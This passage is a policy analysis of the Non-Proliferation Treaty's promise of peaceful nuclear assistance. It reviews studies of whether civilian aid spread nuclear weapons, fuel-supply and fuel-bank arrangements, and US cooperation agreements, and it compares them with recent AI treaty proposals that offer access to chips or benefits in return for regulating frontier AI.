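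A country that receives such help gets designs that already work and can learn from technicians who have made the mistakes before. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan in the 1980s until the enrichment plant they had helped with was fully running. Outside help also lowers the cost and leaves other governments less time to react. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant, handed over a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967.

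The figure of 711 per cent is less precise than it looks. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. The result holds if any one of the three is left out but, as Kroenig acknowledges, is no longer statistically significant if any two are. North Korea, another recipient, tested a bomb in 2006, after the study period. The other eight recipients, including Japan, Brazil and Egypt, are not known to have built one.

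A yes-or-no measure also hides large differences in how much help a country received. Kroenig describes Egypt as a country that suppliers repeatedly turned away, yet the data count it as a recipient because of French help with reprocessing in 1980.

A larger problem with applying the study to Article IV is that the three successful recipients got much more than peaceful assistance. France gave Israel a bomb design, and China gave one to Pakistan along with highly enriched uranium. The Soviet Union lent China parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants partly so that China could deter an American attack. So the study mostly shows that states that try to help another state get the bomb often succeed. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a supplier sells a reprocessing plant for civilian use, as France did to Japan.

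In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical co-operation, the most direct descendant of Atoms for Peace. According to Miller's summary, they found a link between weapons programmes and technical aid on the fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium mining to the handling of used fuel. This is uncomfortable for the IAEA, which also runs the inspections. But the finding concerns one branch of the agency's work, and much of the rest is in fields like medicine and agriculture.

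### Which came first, the help or the wish for a bomb?

All of these studies have difficulty establishing whether civilian help leads to weapons programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for such help, so the two would occur together even if the help made no difference.

Suppose 10 governments out of 100 want a bomb. All 10 sign civilian agreements, because these are useful to them, and so do 30 of the other 90. Five of the 10 then start weapons programmes, and would have done so without the agreements. Five of the 40 states with agreements now have weapons programmes, compared with none of the 60 without. Anyone looking only at these totals would conclude that agreements cause weapons programmes.

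Something like this happened in Sweden. Its government created a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s with the explicit purpose of helping to lay the foundation for a weapons programme, although electricity was the main aim and plutonium a by-product. A data set would not show Sweden's wish for a bomb until the country took some visible step towards one.

Suppliers also choose which countries to help. Fuhrmann argues in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* that states give civilian nuclear help to strengthen their allies, to get closer to the enemies of their enemies, and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier has a reason to want a bomb, but an ally with a nuclear-armed protector may feel less need for one. Suppliers' choices could therefore bias estimates of the effect of assistance in either direction.

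In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's study in the journal that had published it, and Fuhrmann joined the exchange. Better data could settle some of the dispute, for instance if researchers measured assistance by deliveries rather than signed agreements. Motives are harder to establish because there is no yearly record of what governments secretly want.

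Researchers can partly address this problem by adjusting for things that make a bomb attractive, such as a long-running rivalry. Kroenig also matched country-years with sensitive assistance to similar ones without it, and the estimated effect grew to about thirteen times the hazard. But matching accounts only for measured factors, so two countries with the same income and number of rivals can still have very different plans. Miller measures each country's energy programme one year before the weapons outcome to reduce the chance of mistaking effect for cause, but governments can plan more than a year ahead.

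Kroenig ran a more useful check by looking only at 18 countries that were already trying to build a bomb, and so all had the motive. Sensitive assistance still multiplied the hazard by a little over four, down from eight in the original estimate. The drop is what one would expect if part of the original effect came from determined governments seeking out help, and the remaining effect suggests that the help itself also mattered. With so few cases, neither estimate deserves much weight.

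### Power reactors rarely came first

Miller asked a narrower question than Fuhrmann did. He examined whether countries with nuclear power reactors, either operating or under construction, are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and he did not count research reactors. Twenty-eight countries had such an energy programme at some point before 2010 and never pursued a bomb, including several in dangerous regions, such as Finland, Japan and both Germanys.

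Seventeen countries pursued nuclear weapons after 1954, the year the first power reactor was connected to a grid. Ten had a nuclear energy programme at some point while pursuing weapons, but only five started it before their weapons programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Iran's inclusion is doubtful because work on its reactor had stopped when its weapons programme began. Only Argentina had a power reactor running beforehand, and scholars dispute whether the country ever meant to build a bomb.

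The yearly rates show how much depends on a definition:

| Period 1954–2000 | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running | 0.17% | 592 |
| No power reactor running | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |
| Neither | 0.20% | 5,418 |

Countries with a running reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme. When countries still building their first reactor are included, those with an energy programme were more than twice as likely as others to start one. The whole reversal comes from three countries, since the count rises from one case in 592 (0.17 per cent) to four in 780 (0.51 per cent).

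Wealthy industrial countries are more likely to have both reactors and the means to build a bomb. Miller adjusted for this and for political conditions in nine models. Energy programmes were associated with lower odds of pursuing a bomb in seven of them, but none of the associations was statistically significant. In the model that used the broader definition and adjusted for wealth and industry, the odds were 40 per cent higher for countries with an energy programme and about seven times as high for countries with industrial capacity.

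Miller concedes that so few cases make any effect hard to detect. The results count against a large effect of power reactors, but they cannot rule out a moderate one. The same applies to whether an energy programme helped countries that pursued a bomb to acquire one. Four of the nine with an energy programme acquired a bomb, compared with three of the eight without. North Korea is counted among those without, but it could defensibly be moved to the other group because it briefly had power reactors under construction. The figures would then be five of ten with a programme and two of seven without.

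India shows how far the definitions differ:

| Study | What counts | How India counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Agreements on peaceful nuclear co-operation | Received help and built a bomb |
| Kroenig, main test | Enrichment or reprocessing help, weapons-grade material, bomb designs | Built a bomb without such help |
| Kroenig, reactor test | Foreign help in building any reactor | Received help and built a bomb |
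| Miller | Power reactors running or under construction | Had an energy programme before its weapons programme |

Miller counts India as a country with a nuclear energy programme because of its power reactors, but the plutonium for its 1974 test came from a research reactor built with Canadian help. A study of energy programmes therefore cannot rule out that help with research reactors spreads nuclear weapons.

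### Motive, ability and the cost of cheating

The studies are easier to reconcile if one asks separately whether assistance makes a government want a bomb, whether it makes a bomb easier to build, and whether it adds other drawbacks to building one.

There is little good evidence that assistance makes countries want a bomb. Fuhrmann's finding is the main exception, and it is strongest for countries under threat, which already had a motive. In most of Kroenig's models, countries with a long-running rival were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons and allies of nuclear powers were less likely, though the statistical support is modest. A nuclear industry could in principle lobby for a weapons programme to gain money and prestige, but after North Korea's 2006 test, Japanese nuclear officials opposed even discussing a bomb for fear of harming their reprocessing plans.

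Assistance makes a country more able to build nuclear weapons, and how much more depends on what the supplier provides. Help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design can save a determined government years. So can a research reactor, if it makes enough plutonium and no one inspects it. Light-water reactors, the kind in most nuclear power stations, are a less convenient source of plutonium, but what they make could still go into a weapon. General industrial strength seems to matter more than any of this assistance. Kroenig estimates that countries above a certain industrial threshold had about thirty times the proliferation hazard of those below it, and nuclear suppliers don't control whether a country can make steel and generate electricity.

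For anyone designing a bargain, the most interesting of the three questions is whether assistance makes cheating riskier, because this is where assistance can encourage restraint. Miller gives two reasons why a country with an energy programme has more to fear if it cheats. It is easier to watch, since it buys from foreign companies and usually has inspectors in its plants, and it has more to lose, since sanctions could stop its fuel supply.

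The evidence on scrutiny comes from 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries. Analysts underestimated the weapons programmes of countries with a nuclear energy programme in 15 per cent of assessments, compared with 52 per cent for other countries. They overestimated them in 48 per cent of assessments, compared with 15 per cent for other countries. More scrutiny thus made analysts less likely to underestimate a weapons programme and more likely to overestimate it, but hardly more accurate overall. Miller notes that declassified documents may be an unrepresentative sample.

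Iraq benefited because observers expected a bomb programme to grow out of an energy programme. In 1983 the CIA identified no weapons programme there and judged that Iraq would depend critically on a foreign supplier for a reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, mostly unnoticed, and by the 1991 Gulf War was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. A government that wants secrecy may therefore do better without a civilian programme.

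The United States also sanctioned states pursuing nuclear weapons more often when they had an energy programme. It had sanctions in place in 29 per cent of the years with a programme and 9 per cent of the years without one. Miller treats this as a deterrent, since governments can anticipate the penalty.

Taiwan shows how the threat worked. It started a weapons programme and, soon afterwards, an energy programme that ran on American enriched uranium. When Washington pressed it over its nuclear work in 1977, most officials at one meeting argued for giving in, because nuclear plants would soon produce half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Both countries gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Sweden meant its energy programme to lead to a bomb, but the programme came to depend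 on American technology, which gave Washington a way to discourage Sweden from building one.

Miller admits that these are easy cases. All three countries were friendly with the United States, and Taiwan and South Korea also feared losing American military protection, a fear that may have mattered more than fuel. Still, the cases suggest that a supplier gains influence by providing things a recipient has to keep buying. Twelve countries made fuel rods for light-water reactors in 2017, while 31 ran nuclear power programmes. CIRUS gave Canada much less influence, because India could keep the reactor running after the help stopped. An AI supplier would have influence over a recipient only while the recipient needed something from it, such as hosted access or new chips.

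The supplier also has to be willing to use its influence. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s and then waived them when other interests seemed more important. It never threatened France, which built its bomb before American policy hardened in 1964. South Africa faced sanctions, but its leaders had little reason to stop work on the bomb because they believed the sanctions were also about apartheid and would stay in place even if they stopped.

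## Could suppliers give states nuclear power without the means to make weapons material?

A country can run a nuclear power station without making its own fuel. It can buy enriched uranium abroad, use it for a few years, and then store the spent fuel or send it away. Suppliers have tried since the 1970s to hold their customers to this arrangement, because an enrichment plant big enough to fuel even one reactor could supply a weapons programme. A 1,000-megawatt reactor uses about 20 tonnes of uranium a year, and enriching that much to 4 per cent takes about 106,000 units of separative work. The same amount of work could instead produce about 20 of the IAEA's significant quantities of highly enriched uranium.

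The other worry is spent fuel, about 1 per cent of which is plutonium. A year's discharge from that reactor contains around 200 kilograms of plutonium, 25 times what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. A country that has reactors but no plant to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel can generate electricity while remaining far from being able to produce weapons material.

### Rules for exporters

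After India's 1974 test, seven supplier governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and West Germany, began meeting in London to agree on common export rules. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their guidelines in 1978. A member sells reactors, fuel and other listed items only if the buyer promises not to use them for explosives, accepts safeguards, protects the items from theft, and demands the same promises from anyone it transfers them to. For enrichment and reprocessing exports, the 1978 guidelines called only for restraint.

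The group now has 48 member governments, which decide by consensus and apply the rules through their own export laws. In 1992 the group agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear material. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India, which did not meet that condition.

Suppliers took longer to agree on a firm rule for enrichment. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that they refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to every country without a full-scale working plant. The group could not agree on that and in 2011 settled on criteria that any buyer could in principle meet. One criterion is that the buyer have an Additional Protocol or a similar regional arrangement. An Additional Protocol is an optional agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared sites. The United States championed this criterion,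 according to the Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

Refusing to sell a fuel-making plant delays a country that cannot build one, but some countries learn to build their own. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) examines American efforts in the 1970s to keep such plants out of Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan. The United States persuaded France to defer and later cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. Pakistan turned to enrichment instead, under the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Brazil bought an enrichment process from West Germany that performed poorly, then mastered fuel-making on its own in a secret parallel programme.

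### Fuel supply and the return of spent fuel

A supplier that takes back spent fuel also removes the plutonium in it. The Soviet Union did this for power reactors it had built in Eastern Europe and Finland. Russia agreed to similar terms with Iran in 2005 for the reactor at Bushehr, which began producing electricity in 2011. Russia delivers the fuel and Iran is to return it after use. The arrangement addressed the risk from only that reactor, and Iran continued to enrich uranium at other sites.

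The United States had offered Iran a related arrangement in 1976, when the Shah still ruled. Under the "buy back" proposal that Cleary describes, Washington would supply fresh fuel and have the option to buy the spent fuel. Iran could reprocess the spent fuel at home only if the United States declined to buy it and no multinational plant could be arranged. Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, insisted that the United States would buy every time, which would have left Iran with a right it could never use. The Iranian negotiators rejected the proposal.

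Few suppliers besides Russia offer to take back spent fuel from power reactors, probably because voters rarely welcome foreign nuclear waste. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed that a group of supplier states lease fuel to countries that refrained from enrichment and reprocessing. Other governments disliked the condition, and the founding statement of the resulting Global Nuclear Energy Partnership said that members were not giving up any rights. Twenty-five countries joined on those terms, but the leasing scheme never started.

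### Jointly owned plants

If several governments own an enrichment plant together, each can get a share of the fuel without having a plant of its own. Staff from several countries work there, so one owner would struggle to divert uranium or take over the plant without the others noticing. The arrangement does more to limit the spread of technology if the owners share only the fuel and not the designs of the machines.

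Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in the early 1970s and developed centrifuges together. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the company and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. In Eurodif, a French-led company, France kept control of the technology, while Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran invested in return for a share of the enriched uranium. Iran stopped paying after its 1979 revolution, later demanded its share, and never received it. Iranian officials have cited the episode ever since as a reason not to depend on a foreign plant, though Iran's own break with the contract was part of the cause.

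Russia opened a similar centre at Angarsk in Siberia in 2007. Shareholders can buy enrichment services but do not see the technology. Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine took shares, and none of them was close to building an enrichment plant of its own.

American officials also proposed a multinational reprocessing plant to the Shah's government. Cleary quotes the US ambassador, Richard Helms, reporting that Iranians resented the idea "as a device to impose international control" and thought it ridiculous in the Middle East, where they had few close ties with their neighbours. Kissinger defended the approach in public but called it a "fraud" in private. He pointed out that if the host country expelled its foreign partners, their governments might not protest for fear of damaging other interests. The host would then have the plant to itself, which the arrangement was meant to prevent.

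### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Some governments say they need to enrich uranium themselves because a supplier might cut them off for political reasons. To address this concern, the IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, stored at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, in north-eastern Kazakhstan. The reserve was designed to hold up to 90 tonnes, which the IAEA estimates is enough to run a 1,000-megawatt reactor for three years.

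Voluntary contributions paid for the bank. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private organisation in Washington, made the first offer in 2006, with $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. The European Union, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States also contributed. The IAEA puts the initial pledges at $150 million, to cover set-up and estimated running costs until 2036. The agency's board approved the bank in December 2010, with six governments abstaining, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. The first uranium arrived on 17 October 2019 (Dalton, 2019, *LEU Bank / First Delivery Sees $150 Million Kazakhstan Facility Become Operational*), and a second shipment followed that December.

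A country can draw on the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant and the country cannot obtain fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force and be complying with it. The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request qualifies, and the country pays for what it takes.

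No country is known to have drawn on the reserve, and there is little sign that it changed any government's plans. The bank may still be working as insurance, which can be valuable even if it is never used. Cleary attributes the weak demand for such schemes to a world market where nuclear fuel is already plentiful and most countries have no trouble buying it.

The conditions also limit which governments the bank can reassure. A government in a dispute with inspectors is among the most likely to lose its suppliers, but it could not use the bank while out of compliance. Relaxing that condition would mean sending uranium to countries suspected of cheating, and an AI equivalent of the bank would have the same problem. The stock is also small for a country like South Korea, which has more than 20 reactors.

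Members can use the bank without giving up the right to build their own fuel plants. The bank weakens one argument for enrichment, but it does not require any member to stop enriching.

### American agreements that rule out enrichment

US companies cannot sell reactors or nuclear fuel abroad until the US and the buyer's government have concluded a 123 agreement, named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The law requires safeguards on everything transferred. Congress has generally also wanted an Additional Protocol and a promise from the partner not to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. Together, these terms are called the "gold standard" (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*).

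The United Arab Emirates accepted these terms in 2009. It had already decided not to make its own nuclear fuel in a 2008 policy paper, so the agreement with the United States made a voluntary commitment legally binding. South Korean companies then built four reactors at Barakah, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. Taiwan made the same promise in an agreement that took effect in 2014. Few others followed. According to the account published with Cleary's study, a senior State Department official in 2012 disliked the term "gold standard" because it seemed to disparage all the other agreements.

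The UAE also protected itself against being the only country in its region to make the promise. A minute attached to its agreement lets it ask for new terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal.

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement in July 2026, and President Trump sent it to Congress in August. It would run for 30 years and calls for American-designed AP1000 reactors, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). It also requires a two-year study of whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would be commercially viable. If the study finds that it would be, Davenport writes, the United States might build and run a plant there so that Saudi officials had no direct access to the technology. If the study finds that it would not be, Saudi Arabia could reportedly pursue enrichment anyway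 after ten years, alone or with another foreign partner. Two letters that probably contain more detail are classified.

The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) points out that the agreement contemplates enrichment up to 20 per cent. The AP1000 runs on fuel enriched to less than 5 per cent, and at 20 per cent only about a tenth of the work of reaching weapons grade remains. Inspections would also be weaker than under the gold standard. A bilateral safeguards agreement would extend IAEA monitoring only at sites where the two countries work together. Inspectors would have no access to a workshop developing centrifuges, for example, unless it contained nuclear material. Critics take both issues seriously because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb if Iran did.

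The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation" and emphasises American exports and jobs. A better argument for the deal is that Saudi Arabia could buy reactors elsewhere, and the United States would then have less influence over what it built. There are also precedents for allowing a partner to enrich uranium, according to *A Short Half-Life for the "Gold Standard"* (Lovering, 2026). But the United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

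In early December 2026 the Senate was days away from voting on a resolution to block the agreement, but the resolution was unlikely to pass. The Arab Gulf States Institute, a research centre in Washington, expected the deal to come into force before the end of the month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Trump has said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and recognising Israel, although the text contains no such condition.

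South Korea is asking for something similar, but it already has a large nuclear industry, and it renounced both enrichment and reprocessing in a 1992 declaration with North Korea. The American support for South Korean enrichment announced in late 2025 was part of a package that also covered reprocessing, tariffs, nuclear-powered submarines and $350 billion of South Korean investment. These commitments are not legally conditional on one another. Even so, delays in the investment have effectively stalled the security talks since a first meeting in June 2026, according to Ji (2026), in *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*.

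In both cases the United States is bargaining with permission to enrich, which makes it harder to ask the next country to forgo enrichment. There may be many such countries, as the administration was aiming for 20 nuclear deals around the world, according to a document for Congress described by PBS.

### Why an offer of fuel was often not enough

Few countries have enough reactors to make their own fuel plant profitable, so if governments had wanted only fuel, most would have bought it on the market. Those that insisted on having a plant usually had other reasons, which a fuel contract could address only in part or not at all.

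States had reason to fear losing their fuel supply. In 1974 the United States stopped signing new contracts to supply enriched uranium, just as Brazil was planning a large nuclear programme. The United States had also refused Brazil's request for enrichment technology. In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy between two and eight reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The CIA concluded that Brazil had chosen the Germans mainly because they would include an enrichment plant. In India, a US law of 1978 ended American fuel deliveries to the Tarapur power station, which the United States had agreed to supply for decades. France later took over the deliveries and the reactors kept running, but other governments had seen the United States change the terms of a contract after signing it.

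Brazil's military rulers also wanted prestige, and they wanted to overtake Argentina, whose nuclear programme was ahead. Purchased fuel does nothing for either aim.

Equal treatment mattered even to governments that had no immediate plan to build a plant. The NPT already treats countries unequally, and a ban on new enrichment plants would also divide those that make fuel from those that must buy it, with Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil on the favoured side. The Shah's government wanted to be treated no worse than others, and American officials worried that relations would suffer if it felt discriminated against. This helps explain why governments with little interest in enriching uranium still vote against giving up the right.

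Some leaders wanted to keep the option of building a nuclear weapon. After India's nuclear test, an interviewer quoted the Shah as saying that Iran would have a weapon "without any doubt, and sooner than one would think". For a government with that aim, imported fuel is a poor substitute for a plant of its own that could also make weapons material.

The one clear success among Cleary's four cases had little to do with fuel. South Korea decided in December 1974 to seek nuclear weapons and began negotiating with France for a pilot reprocessing plant. The Ford administration threatened to end its help with civilian nuclear power and, more importantly, to withdraw American troops. South Korea cancelled the plant a year later. It faced North Korea across a fortified border, and its largest trading partner was the United States. The United States also had no competing goal that made it hesitate.

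Pakistan had much less to lose. The United States had embargoed arms sales to it during the 1965 war with India, and Pakistan had lost a second war in 1971. In 1976 the Ford administration offered 100 attack aircraft if Pakistan gave up reprocessing. When Pakistan refused, the administration withheld the aircraft but not all military aid. As Kissinger observed, few American arms were reaching Pakistan anyway, so the penalty changed little.

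The United States hardly pressed West Germany at the top level over its nuclear sale to Brazil. Ford and Kissinger met Chancellor Helmut Schmidt three times in 1975 without raising the sale, because they did not want to endanger a close alliance. They did obtain IAEA safeguards on the technology and a role for German staff in running the enrichment project.

The Shah's government gave way on reprocessing after Jimmy Carter took office with a tougher policy and Congress restricted aid to countries that received the technology. Negotiators initialled an agreement in August 1978 that barred Iran from reprocessing American-supplied fuel on its own soil, but neither leader signed it before the revolution.

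Four cases from one decade cannot establish a general rule, and the four countries also differed in how badly they wanted a bomb. Cleary judges that the deciding factor was usually whether a government considered its relationship with Washington vital and believed that making fuel would endanger it. The UAE fits this explanation because it relied on American protection and wanted reactors quickly. Offers of fuel probably work best with countries already inclined to accept them.

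### Did recipients get what Article IV promised?

Countries that wanted power reactors and could pay for them usually got them. By Lovering's count, the United States alone exported more than 60 commercial reactors to 17 countries in return for security standards and safeguards. Poorer countries have mostly received something other than power reactors, and South Africa is still the only country in sub-Saharan Africa with a nuclear power station.

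Poorer members receive help largely through the IAEA's technical co-operation programme, which works in around 150 countries and territories. It trains specialists and provides equipment for work such as cancer treatment, crop breeding, pest control and finding groundwater. Goodman's figure of $156 million for 2024 is roughly $1 million per country or territory, while a single large reactor costs several billion dollars. Whatever its effect on proliferation, this help could never have paid for the electricity that Eisenhower spoke of in 1953.

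Developing countries have long objected that the treaty's inspections have guaranteed funding while its benefits depend on donations. Member states have to pay for inspections through the IAEA's regular budget, according to a fixed scale. Most of the money for technical co-operation comes from a separate fund, to which each government is asked to contribute a suggested amount. In the early 2020s the fund's yearly target was around €90 million, and members paid roughly nine-tenths of it or more. Developing countries want funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable", a phrase they have written into the agency's resolutions.

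Donor governments reply that payments have come close to the target, that spending has grown over the decades, and that they give extra money for particular projects. In 2010 the United States started the Peaceful Uses Initiative to fund such projects and pledged $50 million over five years. But donors choose which projects get the extra money, and they can stop giving it at any time.

The second complaint, which Non-Aligned countries have made at one review conference after another, is that suppliers impose "undue restrictions" on sales to developing countries. They object that the Nuclear Suppliers Group sets rules for everyone's trade although most of them are not members, and that some of those rules go beyond what the treaty requires. The exemption for India strengthened their case. India gained access to reactors and fuel even though it had stayed outside the treaty and tested nuclear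 weapons, while treaty members still had to keep all their promises to qualify.

The suppliers answer that Article III forbids nuclear exports without safeguards, and that Article IV ties the right to peaceful use to the ban on weapons. They also argue that common rules increase trade, because companies and governments sell more readily when they trust the buyer not to misuse the goods. The trade argument is persuasive for reactors and fuel, which dozens of countries have bought under the rules, but less so for enrichment technology, which suppliers have rarely sold. For most developing countries, though, the main obstacle to nuclear power has been its price.

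## What have AI treaty proposals offered states that give up frontier development?

Under Article IV, parties made a general commitment to help one another, and states that could not pay for a reactor mostly received smaller forms of help. AI agreements drafted since 2023 involve the same choice about how firmly to promise access. Most focus far more on limits and inspections, and treat access mainly as a reason for states to join. Several do not require states to give up frontier development, so much of what they offer is not, strictly speaking, guaranteed access in return for forgoing it.

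### Benefits in return for regulation

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) makes the most generous offer. It proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form a group whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and jointly keep non-members from building or acquiring high-risk systems. The allies could keep these systems from non-members because they account for more than 90 per cent of the value of the supply chain for advanced chips.

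Recipient states would choose their benefits from a menu:

- subsidised use of frontier models
- help with tailoring models to local needs
- inference capacity reserved for the state
- help with building up skills and institutions at home
- cash

Cash would let a government decide for itself what it needs, whereas IAEA technical co-operation consists largely of training and equipment. O'Keefe expects needs to differ from state to state. He wants likely recipients to take the lead in describing what would attract them, partly because some developing countries feel the IAEA's programmes have fallen short of their promises, and partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

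In exchange, a recipient would hold any frontier AI within its borders to common safety standards, monitor the largest providers of computing power, and help restrict what non-members can buy. It would not have to forgo frontier development, and a member could train the world's most capable model under approved rules and remain in good standing. The scheme would not cover models without dangerous capabilities. For a state with no frontier developer, the duties would therefore be light at first. It would lose some freedom to trade with non-members and the chance to attract AI companies by offering lax rules.

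A central organisation would publish the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts could inspect members, members could assess each other, and powerful governments would also use their own intelligence services and diplomacy. O'Keefe does not specify who would make the final decision on whether a state had broken the rules. A state that broke them could be expelled, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe also leaves open whether only democracies could join, but accepts that the scheme would be much weaker without China if China succeeded in building its own chip industry.

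Under O'Keefe's proposal, states that stand to gain most from frontier AI "would be obligated to contribute" to programmes that spread its benefits. This is firmer than the voluntary funding of the IAEA's technical co-operation, but O'Keefe sets no amount and no formula for dividing the cost. The duty is also to contribute to programmes in general, so a recipient that got less than it expected could not claim it was owed a specific amount. O'Keefe concedes that an attractive and just system of benefit-sharing is still far from worked out, and that arms-control bodies have persistently struggled for money.

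### Permission to buy chips

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge relies more on trade. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024 and posted in 2025, proposes an International AI Agency with two roles, like the IAEA. It would set standards for frontier AI and check that developers met them, and it would also promote research and access. Harry Law and Lewis Ho had asked in 2023 whether the IAEA's dual role could be a model for governing AI. Belfield's agency could provide training, computing infrastructure and joint projects that use AI for public goods, but he does not say how much of this any state would receive.

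The main inducement is a separate Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant with its standards. Belfield takes this idea from Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards. Compliant states could buy the chips, but no member would have to sell or subsidise them, so the agreement has no counterpart to the duty to help in Article IV.

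The restriction would affect few buyers, because it covers about 0.00026 per cent of all chips. It would matter a great deal to those buyers, because new generations replace old ones so quickly that a state could not stockpile enough chips to stay competitive after its supply stopped.

This arrangement rewards regulated development and does not require states to forgo it. Belfield writes that the agency "would not seek to prevent frontier AI development" and would promote it under safe and secure conditions. A state with a credible regulator may import chips on the same terms whether or not it trains a frontier model, so it gets nothing extra for not training one.

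There is a reasonable case for this design. Belfield is mainly worried about training that is secret, unsafe or poorly protected from theft, and a good regulator addresses those problems wherever the training happens. Cost would also keep the number of developers small, since few states could pay for frontier training with or without a treaty. On the trends Belfield describes, a frontier training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, and require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. But cost also limits the value of the offer. For a poor state, permission to buy advanced chips is worth about as much as the bare right to nuclear energy in Article IV's first paragraph.

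The agency would assess compliance, and the exporting states would act on its findings. Belfield thinks the agency would most likely consist of American allies, without China. A state that lost access to chips could regain it by complying again. Large buyers without effective regulation of frontier AI, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent the condition.

Robert Trager and others proposed a related scheme in 2023, in which an International AI Organisation would certify whole jurisdictions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that, to be certified, a state would have to meet international standards and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Companies would need a licence to train models above a threshold that the review gives as 10^24 FLOP. Trager and others chose trade as the incentive because an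 earlier study had found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

Under Trager's proposal, a certified state would keep its access to other members' AI products on commercial terms, and an uncertified state would face their trade restrictions. Like the Secure Chips Agreement, the proposal offers market access in return for regulation. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres, as the IAEA monitors nuclear facilities, while Trager's organisation would assess how well a government regulates, as the international aviation body does. Trager's approach could be harder on states with weak administrations, because every AI company in a country could lose its foreign customers if the regulator did its job poorly.

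### A training limit for every party

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that AI far smarter than humans would probably cause a catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. Of the AI treaty proposals, MIRI's draft comes closest to having states give up frontier development, including the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text and a commentary. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, covers the same fifteen articles.

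The draft sets its limits in FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule for every party |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report and approval |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, when further training a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are well below the frontier. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about three times that much to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of computing and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

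The limit would therefore affect states that have never been near the frontier. A thousand H100s, the Nvidia chips that the draft uses as its unit of computing power, would cost a state roughly $31 million at 2025 prices. At the speed the commentary assumes, about 10^15 operations a second per chip, they would pass 10^22 FLOP in under three hours and 10^24 in about twelve days.

A training run slightly larger than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal under MIRI's draft and would need a licence under the scheme of Trager and others. Chips for Peace would regulate it only if the resulting model had dangerous capabilities. Belfield describes a usual threshold for extra scrutiny of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times higher. MIRI's is the only one of these proposals that would clearly take away something many ordinary states could do now.

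#### What a party would receive

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, parties could own and use AI chips in large numbers. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, which only parties could have. Sales of AI chips between parties would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to anyone else a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues describe this as a positive incentive to join.

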